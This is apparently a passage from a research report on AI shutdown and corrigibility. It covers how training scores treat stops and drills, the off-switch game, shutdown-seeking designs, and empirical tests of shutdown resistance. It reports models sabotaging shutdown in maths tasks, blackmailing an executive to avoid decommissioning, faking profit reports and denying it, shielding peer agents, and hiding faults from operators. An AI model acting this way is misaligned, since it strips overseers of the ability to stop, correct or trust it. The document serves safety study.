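The scheme doesn't cover quarantine, because the run continues. Thornley wants a neutral robot to avoid being hit by cars, and so lets it accept losses to avoid any incapacity that doesn't come from the shutdown signal. A quarantined agent is in the same position. If ten hours without an outside network would reduce its output from 200 tasks to 180, it will give up as many as 19 tasks to avoid the quarantine.

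Developers could try to extend the idea by training the agent to have no preference between runs in which stop, rollback and quarantine signals arrive at different times. But if each signal can arrive in any of 40 hours or not at all, there are 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 combinations. Cullen and colleagues trained on groups of 32 runs, far too few for an agent to try each combination once.

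## The case for letting a stop affect the score

The schemes described so far aim to leave a policy with nothing to gain or lose from being stopped. That suits drills, but works less well for a stop for cause, because the policy should then change.

### Stops as evidence of a fault

Suppose the office agent can skip a checking step and finish six tasks an hour instead of five. If operators notice the missing checks, they stop the agent at hour 20 for the rest of the run. The agent can also hide what it is doing, which takes as much time as ten tasks.

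| How operators score the run | Does the checks | Skips them, gets stopped | Skips them, hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the stopped hours | 200 | 240 | 230 |
| Count only finished work | 200 | 120 | 230 |
| Credit the stopped hours, deduct 100 for a confirmed fault | 200 | 140 | 230 |

If the agent receives full credit for the stop, it scores highest by skipping the checks openly, so training strengthens the fault that led the operators to stop it. Deleting the stopped hours has a similar effect, because the agent then records six tasks an hour instead of five. If the operators count only finished work, skipping the checks openly no longer raises the agent's score, but hiding the skipped checks does. Once the operators have found the fault, the agent can also gain 120 tasks by preventing the stop.

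In the last row, the agent loses 100 tasks because operators confirmed a fault, whether or not they then manage to stop the agent, so it gains nothing by resisting the stop. It still has a reason to hide the fault, as it would under any penalty for faults. Operators can weaken that reason only by getting better at finding faults.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, designed a learner that works out from stops what people object to. They imagine a passenger in a self-driving car whose discomfort builds up until the passenger ends the ride. Each action has a hidden cost c, and the chance of a stop at step h is

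ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant b sets the chance of a stop when no costs have built up. With b = 4, the chance of a stop at each step is 1.8% when there are no costs, 12% when they total 2, and 50% when they total 4. The agent never sees the costs, but it can estimate them from the steps where a stop came and the far more numerous steps where none did. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action.

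They tested this on a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. The agent could see the coins but had to infer the dislike from the passenger's stops. In another, five people marked the points at which they would end a ride, and a model trained on 512 of their stops simulated the passenger.

| Learner | Reward, coins | Reward, human stops |
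|---|---|---|
| Standard policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimates the hidden costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Estimates the costs and pays them as a penalty | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Estimating what caused a stop worked better than penalising the stop. But every learner in the table had a reason to avoid stops, because a stop ended the run and all later reward, so the experiment didn't include a learner for which stops were neutral. Tennenholtz and colleagues see this incentive as helpful, because an agent that pleases its passenger travels further and collects more reward. An agent that jammed the passenger's stop button would also travel further, but the game offered no such action.

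If a stop takes away the reward from the rest of the run, that loss can also outweigh anything else the policy might learn from the stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy that an expert could halt with an emergency stop. When the training code recorded each stop as the end of the task, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even with the reward added for fine-tuning set to zero. Recording stops as cut-offs, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for time limits, fixed the problem. Training can then attach a separate reward to a stop without also taking away everything the policy might have earned afterwards.

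In Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, a randomly timed drill belongs to the constant b, since it is equally likely whatever the agent does. Unlabelled drills make the real costs harder to estimate, and if they happen more often during one kind of work, the learner will treat that work as something people object to. An agent can therefore learn from stops for cause while drills are scored neutrally, and it learns better if operators keep drills out of the data.

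### An agent unsure of what people want

An agent may also accept a stop because of what the stop tells it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for that person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
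- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person, who knows U, lets it act if U is positive and switches it off otherwise.

Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

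Suppose the office agent is considering a bulk update to customer records. It estimates that the update has an 80% chance of being worth ten tasks to the operators and a 20% chance of doing as much damage as losing 20 tasks.

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The agent gains 4 by waiting, which is the average damage that the operators' veto prevents. It needs no credit or bonus to accept the veto.

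The gain from waiting shrinks if the operators make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the agent waits only if e is below a third. An agent that is certain the update is worth 10 expects only 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so any chance of error makes it act alone. Acting alone is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

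Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the game to an agent that learns a person's values from their choices. They prove that if the person sometimes errs, an agent that works from single best guesses, with no measure of its own uncertainty, will always evade supervision. They add that the usual way of collecting preferences makes people look more error-prone than they are. Someone who has to rank two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and the agent will take this for a mistake.

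Developers also can't just make an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### How the incentive to defer breaks down

The argument assumes that the agent's beliefs don't rule out the truth. Carey's examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* concern an agent whose programmers may have made a sign error. One action is worth 2 − 52θ points to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the agent has the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ.

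When the person orders a shutdown, the faulty agent treats the order as evidence about θ. Its formula values the action at either 2 or 54, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. In the 5% of cases that combine the sign error with θ = 1, it goes ahead and the person loses 50 points, which alone lowers the average by 2.5 points. No other outcome brings more than 2 points, so the person does better without the agent.

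A hard-coded stop, which works regardless of the agent's beliefs, raises the average to 0.9. But the loss returns if the agent can take a route that avoids the only place where the stop works. Carey objects that people keep an off switch in case other safeguards fail, and that the agent's beliefs about what people want are one of those safeguards.

The game also lasts for only one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the person answers the first proposal with an order to shut down, the agent learns that the first action is harmful. But the second action might still be useful in the 99 rounds that remain, so instead of shutting down, the agent idles for a round and then proposes it. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", largely solves this, because an order to shut down then means that no action is worth taking.

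Questions take up people's time, too. In the example of the bulk update, the agent gains 4 tasks by waiting, so it will act without asking if the question would take up operator time worth more than 4 tasks. An assistant robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be very safe but almost useless. These failures are fairly mild, since the agent either idles or goes ahead with something it has good reason to think useful, whereas Carey's faulty agent carries out a plan that someone has just rejected.

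Private information causes a different problem. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants an AI to run code that deletes some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

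| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person must decide based only on the version. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person can infer that any code awaiting approval is modern, and blocks it on version 1.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore does better by bypassing the off switch for legacy code, even though it shares the person's goal and the person makes no mistakes.

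Giving people more information can make the AI wait for them less often. In another version of the example, the AI always waits when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but acts alone on one type of code when the person knows the whole number. Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the AI send one more kind of message can take it from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best policies.

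An agent may have a source of information about U other than the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### What a drill means to a deferential agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person's decision to switch a robot off from a random failure such as a lightning strike. The robot gains by allowing the person to switch it off because that decision depends on how much the robot's action is worth to the person. A drill resembles a random failure, because operators hold it whether the agent's plan is good or bad.

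Suppose a drill cancels the bulk update with probability d, and otherwise the operators judge the update correctly. Waiting is then worth (1 − d) × 8, which is more than the 4 from acting at once if d is below a half. So an agent that can't tell drills from stops based on the operators' judgment will still wait when drills are fairly common. If it knows that today's stop is a drill, however, waiting is worth 0 and it does better to evade the stop. An agent that knew how much the operators valued a tested off switch would take that into account, but it would do better to wait only if the drill was worth more than 4 tasks to them.

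An agent that could never tell drills from vetoes would learn false lessons. With d at 10%, 100 proposed updates lead to ten drills and 18 vetoes, and eight of the ten drills interrupt good updates. An agent that treats every stop as a veto will therefore wrongly conclude that a good update was harmful in eight of the 28 stops, and may drop that kind of work. The agent needs to know whether a stop was a drill by the time it learns from it.

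Once an agent can tell drills from vetoes, the off-switch game gives it no reason to tolerate drills, so neutral scoring has to supply one. If operators credit an update cancelled by a drill with the 4 tasks it was worth on average, the agent gains nothing by evading a drill it recognises. Crediting a vetoed update in the same way would be a mistake, because it would reward the agent for proposing harmful updates. Operators can therefore combine the two approaches by applying neutral scoring to drills and letting vetoes affect the score.

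### Obedience ranked above every task

In the off-switch game, the AI decides whether to defer through a calculation that can also favor not deferring. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of work, and argue that a penalty can't achieve the same result.

They argue that a fixed penalty can be too small. A deduction of 20 tasks kept the office agent from blocking a two-hour drill, but it wouldn't be enough if a longer shutdown would make the agent lose 100 tasks. The penalty has to exceed everything the agent could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks, without a fixed limit. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because adding an infinite bonus for obedience to 190 tasks gives the same total as adding it to ten, so an obedient agent would have no reason to work well.

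Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. It compares obedience first, and the number of tasks only settles ties. If 1 stands for obeying and 0 for disobeying, then

(1, 190) > (1, 150) > (0, 199) > (0, 100)

The first entry in the score is 1 if the agent stops when someone orders a stop, or carries on when nobody does, so the agent gains nothing by shutting itself down without being told to. A disobedient run always scores below an obedient one, however many tasks it completes, but between two obedient runs, 190 tasks still score higher than 150.

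An agent may not learn this ranking from examples of people's preferences. If the examples leave out which instruction was in force, the agent learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common, and will then always try to cause a shutdown or always try to prevent one. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the obedience entry and letting the agent learn only how people value its work.

Strict rankings work poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues expect less trouble with shutdown, because the order to shut down is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as they do by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But some uncertainty remains, and if the office agent could raise its chance of obeying the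 next order from 99.99% to 99.999% by testing its stop function for 40 hours, under a strict ranking it would do so and finish no tasks.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a longer ranking:

1. waiting for approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task well

Nayebi's agent adds up the five with finite weights, from α₁ for the first to α₅ for the last. For a single decision this is enough, because the value of the task lies between −B and B. Acting without approval lowers the first term from +1 to −1, and one condition on the weights is that this loss exceeds anything the agent could gain elsewhere:

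α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

So a finite penalty can work if the agent's possible gain has a known limit, as it does for the office agent in a single 40-hour run but not for an agent that works indefinitely without discounting.

Over many rounds, one act of disobedience can bring gains in every later round. Nayebi's proof for this case requires each safety margin, the amount by which breaking a rule loses more than it can gain, to exceed

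2Bₘₐₓ × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and Bₘₐₓ is the sum of the four safety weights and Bα₅. Raising all the weights doesn't help, because that raises Bₘₐₓ in the same proportion. Together with the other conditions on the weights, this requirement can be met only if γ is below 0.1, so that a task in the next round counts for less than a tenth of a task now. A more patient agent might still obey, since the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. But the proof doesn't cover an agent that plans its work over 40 hours. Nayebi's agent also has to wait for approval before every action, like the robot that asks about each mug.

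Neutral scoring is still needed when obedience is ranked first. An agent that gives up one task to talk the operators out of a drill never disobeys an order, so its run ranks as (1, 199), above the (1, 190) of a run with the drill. Nayebi's agent couldn't lie to the operators or disable the switch, but it could truthfully list reasons to postpone the drill. The ranking governs how the agent responds to an order, so a credit for the drill is still needed to remove its incentive to influence whether the order comes. Ranking obedience first does let operators reduce the score after a stop for cause without giving the agent a reason to defy the stop, although the agent may still try to hide the fault.

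### Agents that seek their own shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers could train such an AI with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some of the dangerous subgoals that other goals lead to. They also argue that it would act as a tripwire, because it would shut itself down if it became able to, and people would then learn that it had become dangerously capable.

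*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how an AI whose primary goal is to shut down could still be useful. Its secondary goal, if it can't shut down, is to do its job. Developers place it in a deliberately weak sandbox, or restricted computing environment, inside another that is as strong as possible. A button between the two shuts the AI down. Any ability that would worry people should also let the AI out of the inner sandbox. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting a page, its quickest way to shut down would be to use that website.

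The obvious danger is that the AI will misbehave to get itself stopped. Soares and colleagues raised this problem for agents that receive too large a reward for shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the related worry that the AI will manipulate people into shutting it down. Conitzer's design addresses the danger by giving the AI a harmless way to be stopped that is easier than any harmful one. That may work for an AI that would need unusual abilities to do damage. The office agent doesn't need any, because it already has permission to edit customer records. If the operators shut it down whenever it deletes records, it can reach its primary goal in minutes. They could leave the button within reach, but then it would press the button and do no work. Or they could respond to damage differently, perhaps by cutting off its access while leaving it running.

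Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this scheme would never create a dangerous AI, on four conditions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes at once and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

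Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. *The Law of Stop* (2026) singles out the fourth as one that no engineer can guarantee. After a shutdown, developers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and each attempt would weaken the safeguard.

The third condition can also fail. An AI trained to complete every objective it receives might put off its shutdown until it had finished its job, perhaps making large changes to the world in the process. It might also start other AIs to make sure it stayed off. Even if it behaves as intended, it may waste effort looking for an escape route, though Conitzer expects a well-designed agent would soon give up and turn to its job. Or it may find an escape route only after years of service, when people depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an AI either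 sees at once or never finds.

Shutdown-seeking conflicts with neutral scoring more than the other approaches do. A drill fulfills the agent's goal, so the agent has an incentive to provoke drills, as if the operators had deliberately set the credit for them too high. It also has an incentive to prevent the restart afterwards. A quarantine is meant to keep the agent enclosed, but its goal leads it to break out.

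Operators could reduce the conflict by defining the primary goal as permanent shutdown through the designated button and scoring drills neutrally within the secondary goal. This would fit Conitzer's view of the scheme as a failsafe to use alongside other methods. But the agent would still gain by making a two-hour pause permanent, so a drill would be safe only if the agent had no more influence over its restart than over the button.

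## What shutdown tests on language models show

Researchers who test whether a language model will let them stop it don't usually keep a score that the stop could lower. If the model resists, the cause lies in its prompt or its earlier training. The model may have an unfinished task, it may have learned from training on scores that finishing tasks is rewarded, or it may be responding to something else, such as a dramatic setting that resembles a puzzle. Researchers can check for the first cause by removing the task. The second matters most for how operators should score drills, but it is harder to check because researchers would have to change the training as well as the prompt.

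### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of Palisade Research, reported the best-known experiments in 2025 and published a larger study in 2026. In the test, a model solves a series of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it receives a warning that the next use of the command will shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

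The larger study covered 13 models in over 100,000 trials, according to *The Law of Stop*. ScienceAlert reports that eight of the 13 interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instructions about it, and that six did so when instructed to allow it. A model that interfered once counts the same in these totals as one that interfered in most trials, although the rates differed widely. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* gives 23% for OpenAI's o3 and more than 90% for xAI's Grok 4.

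Schlatter and colleagues also tried a firmer instruction, which told models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't completed the task and to put this before any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance mostly fell but did not disappear, and that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. When Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which should carry more authority, most of the models they tested became more likely to resist.

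Telling models that they would never run again increased their resistance particularly strongly. Schlatter and colleagues suspect that such wording leads models to infer that the situation is fictional, but doubt that this explains all the resistance.

Thorstad suggests that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and questions whether resistance in a few tests shows that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. The more immediate difficulty for drills is that the models always had problems left to solve when the warning came. Shutdown would have ended both the task and the model's operation, so these trials alone can't show which of the two the resistance protected.

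### Putting shutdown first

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to separate the two explanations named in their title, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model had to fetch maths problems until none remained and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a warning that fetching another would shut the model down. If the model fetched it anyway, it could not submit the answers it already had.

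They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions to comply if a shutdown warning comes | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instructions about shutdown, but the request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

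OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs of each model. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that more runs might reveal some resistance.

The 7% in the first row is less alarming than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model fetched the next problem immediately. A model that first saved its results or submitted its answers early failed, though an operator might want an agent to save its work before a drill. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

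The evidence suggests that the models resist shutdown because their task is unfinished. In the last row, the original instructions stay the same and only the conflict with the task is removed, and resistance disappears. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Whenever Gemini failed to comply under the ordinary instruction to do so, it wrote that it needed a way to finish the task, or at least to avoid losing its progress.

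Gemini also often considered whether the warning was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the failures without any instructions about shutdown and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an instruction to comply. In the discussion below the post, one author compares the test to an escape room. A player told that picking up the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

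The two groups got different results with similar instructions, and the wording seems to be part of the reason. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their test, they worked less well than the prompts the pair had written. But the wording doesn't explain why a model would resist at all after reading that shutdown comes first. Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience whose article Digi24 reports, calls this an open question. He also argues that the tests don't show a wish to survive, because the models gained only a chance to continue the task by resisting.

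A commenter on the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is itself worrying, because an agent that does so for a maths quiz is already following the usual argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. On this view, the clearer instructions outweigh that reasoning in one case but do not remove it. A co-author replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries between settings, because people can limit the first kind by writing better prompts.

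The reply is right that an operator who knows an agent's task may conflict with a drill, and who wants the agent to accept drills, should tell it that drills take priority. That one sentence may remove most of the resistance. But an agent at work nearly always has an unfinished task, so the conflict will arise at nearly every drill.

### Stop requests in recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests requests to stop during ordinary agent work, a more natural setting than a quiz with a sudden warning. It replays a record of that work up to some point, inserts the request, and checks what the model does next. The study used 50 records from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks of programming and command-line tasks, and SWE-chat holds real developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models each received six kinds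 of request at ten points in every record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the work as non-compliance. The last column of the table shows earlier tests, in which the models could not check who had sent the request.

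| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

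The contrast between Grok 4.6 here and Grok 4 in the Palisade study does not measure progress, because the tests differ in too many ways. The table does show how much a model's response can depend on whether it trusts the request. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check. This caution helps against fake requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid one in data that the agent was reading, Fable 5 stopped in one of 32 cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26.

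In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had asked for a signature check and learned that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender isn't the only cause.

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. In a quarter to a third of them, depending on the collection, the agent said that the task came first or that it had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, this happened in about one in a hundred requests. Kimi, for instance, confirmed that one request was genuine but still postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. When it read that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The labels are based on what the agents wrote, which may not be why they didn't comply, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses gave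 no reason.

Resistance has at least two causes, and their balance depends on the model and the kind of task. If the unfinished task were the only cause, resistance should change as the task nears its end. On SWE-bench it rises from 0.3% of requests in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rate rises from 1.6% to 6.1%. Models also claim more often to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaks at 4.5% around the middle and drops to 1.9% at the end, while Qwen's falls from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it stops calling the requests suspicious. In SWE-chat, the rate stays between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout.

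In all three collections, models resisted least when they read that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which leaves nothing to finish. This fits the explanation that models resist because their task is unfinished, but only loosely, since models resisted a manager's order to halt even less in the tests without a signature check.

The request closest to a drill is what Biyani and colleagues call a scheduled shutdown. It had the highest rate of any request on Terminal-Bench, 6.4%, and agents that didn't comply with it usually put the task first. But the agent learns only that someone has issued a shutdown signal and that it must stop at once, not that the stop was planned or that it might resume afterwards.

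Biyani and colleagues note that their method tests what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request, not whether it tries to keep people from making one. An agent that talked its operators out of every shutdown would appear fully compliant. This is a serious gap for drills, because much of the behavior rewarded by a score that counts drills happens before anyone gives an order. For example, an office agent could put off a drill by starting a long job and still obey every request it received.

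### Stopping a partner

In September 2026, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford published a study of whether AI agents interfere when someone shuts down another agent. Financial Express reports that across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. An unfinished task can't explain these results.

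According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), Knecht and colleagues asked AI agents only to examine their surroundings, so that the agents had no task to finish that could compete with the shutdown. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost completely stopped them from interfering with the shutdown, but the interference returned when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

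In the Palisade trials a task seems to have caused resistance, but here an unrelated task nearly removed it. There are two possible explanations, neither of which involves a score. An agent with nothing else to do may treat the shutdown as its task, much as Gemini took the warning for part of a puzzle. Agents may also be loyal to a partner, since they interfered less on behalf of one they didn't know.

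Agents also interfered more when the shutdown seemed harder to reverse, and much less when their surroundings presented it as routine. Both findings are encouraging for drills, because a monthly two-hour pause is reversible and routine. Explicitly banning interference reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

Another agent's presence can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced shutdown decisions with and without a peer present. GPT-4o chose to preserve itself in 1% of cases without a peer and 43% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2% and 83%. A model that passes a shutdown test alone may therefore fail it when a peer is present.

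Scoring agents as a team would add a motive that these experiments left out. If three agents share one total and a drill for one of them makes the team miss ten tasks, all three gain by preventing the drill. To remove that motive, the operators would have to credit the missed tasks to the team's total, not only to the stopped agent's own record.

### Replacement and retraining

The closest evidence on how models respond to rollback comes from tests that threaten them with replacement, and the results differ sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all complied when Rajamanoharan and Nanda warned them that a newer model would replace them. *The Law of Stop* summarises an Anthropic study in which leading models in a simulated company learned that an executive was about to decommission them. They blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs.

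The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had just told their models that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. The Anthropic study gave its models a threat, a way to stop it and plenty of dramatic detail.

A variant of the Anthropic study, quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, is more relevant to rollback. The models had no assigned goal and learned that their replacement would pursue exactly the same priorities and perform better. Most still resorted to blackmail, although by the reasoning of Soares and colleagues, an agent has little to lose if its successor pursues the same goal at least as well. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the new model. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it, and a few just stated that self-preservation was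 critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of motives, including distrust of the set-up. Nobody scored the models in this test either, so it doesn't support the idea that fairer scoring would have prevented the blackmail.

*The Law of Stop* also mentions a case study in which financial agents' survival was tied to their performance. Agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied having done so. The threat of removal seems to have led them to falsify the score. An owner who rolls back whichever version scores lowest creates the same pressure, even if drills never affect the score.

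Retraining is harder to study than shutdown because a model can avoid it by performing well. Graders have no reason to change a model that behaves as they want, even if it would behave differently when ungraded. Højmark and colleagues' account of reward-seeking includes models that might seek approval to avoid modification, but their experiments can't distinguish these from models that seek approval for its own sake.

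### What models do for a grader

None of the shutdown tests varies what a model expects a score to reward. Højmark and colleagues varied this in a setting other than shutdown, by training copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards. Late versions of o3 changed their behaviour far more than early ones.

Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preferences against the developers'. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developers prefer single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. They didn't just state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and produce the behaviour it predicts the testers want. Documents about the grader alone didn't work either. In preliminary trials, models that learned one party's preference inferred that other parties shared it, so a change in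 behaviour didn't show whose preference the model was acting on.

If p₁ is how often the first copy shows a behaviour and p₂ how often the second does, their measure is

gap = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

On this scale, an effect is visible even when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. In the test described above, in which o3 could finish its task only by breaking a promise, the gap is about 4.2 for the late version and about 0.7 for the earlier one.

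Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour widened as o3's training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed flat or changed less. The training had made o3 more responsive to its grader in particular, not just more suggestible. Training that rewards cheating had a larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

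These results suggest that a policy could respond to its beliefs about how drills are scored as well as to the actual scoring. Suppose a model was trained mostly on tasks where an unfinished attempt scored nothing. Its new owner scores drills neutrally, but the model has had no chance to learn this and may still avoid them. The developer would then have to start neutral scoring during training, or the owner would have to convince the model that drills don't count against it.

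A released model, which has had safety training, would probably respond less than these versions of o3. The late version also broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as when it believed that finishing was rewarded. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. That supports telling models truthfully that a score is neutral, although nobody has tried the experiment with drills.

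Training may make models attend to the grader because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, tracking a grader's preferences works in many settings. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, in which a policy can earn high reward either by thinking about reward or by other behaviour that happens to score well. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

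If 1,000 rounds of training are divided equally among 50 kinds of task, a habit that works in only one kind has 20 rounds in which training can strengthen it, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards has all 1,000. With only two kinds of task, the narrow habit would have 500. Developers now train models on many kinds of work, so if this reasoning holds, a score that penalises drills in some kinds could affect behaviour in the others.

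### The missing comparison

These studies don't show whether excluding drills from the score changes how much a language model resists them, because none trains the same model with and without drills in the score and compares the two versions. Cullen and colleagues came closest by comparing models trained on an ordinary reward with models trained on DReST, but their models answered written questions about shutdown, and no drill interrupted their work.

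In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues used GRPO to train a very simple policy, a table of probabilities, and rewarded only the quality of each action. A trait that correlated with quality became more common even though it earned no reward itself, and a trait that correlated negatively with quality became rarer. Obstruction correlates with a higher score if drills count toward it, and with a slightly lower score if operators give full credit for the drills. In theory, resistance should therefore grow in the first case and slowly shrink in the second.

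To test this, researchers could train three versions from the same starting model, on the same tasks and for the same length of time:

- one whose score counts only finished work, with drills at random times
- one with the same drills, but with a credit for the work they prevent
- one without any drills

The third version is needed because training on tasks may itself teach a model to insist on finishing. If all three versions resist shutdown equally by the end, the cause is the emphasis on finished work, and scoring drills neutrally won't fix it. If only the first resists more than it did at the start, the score is the cause.

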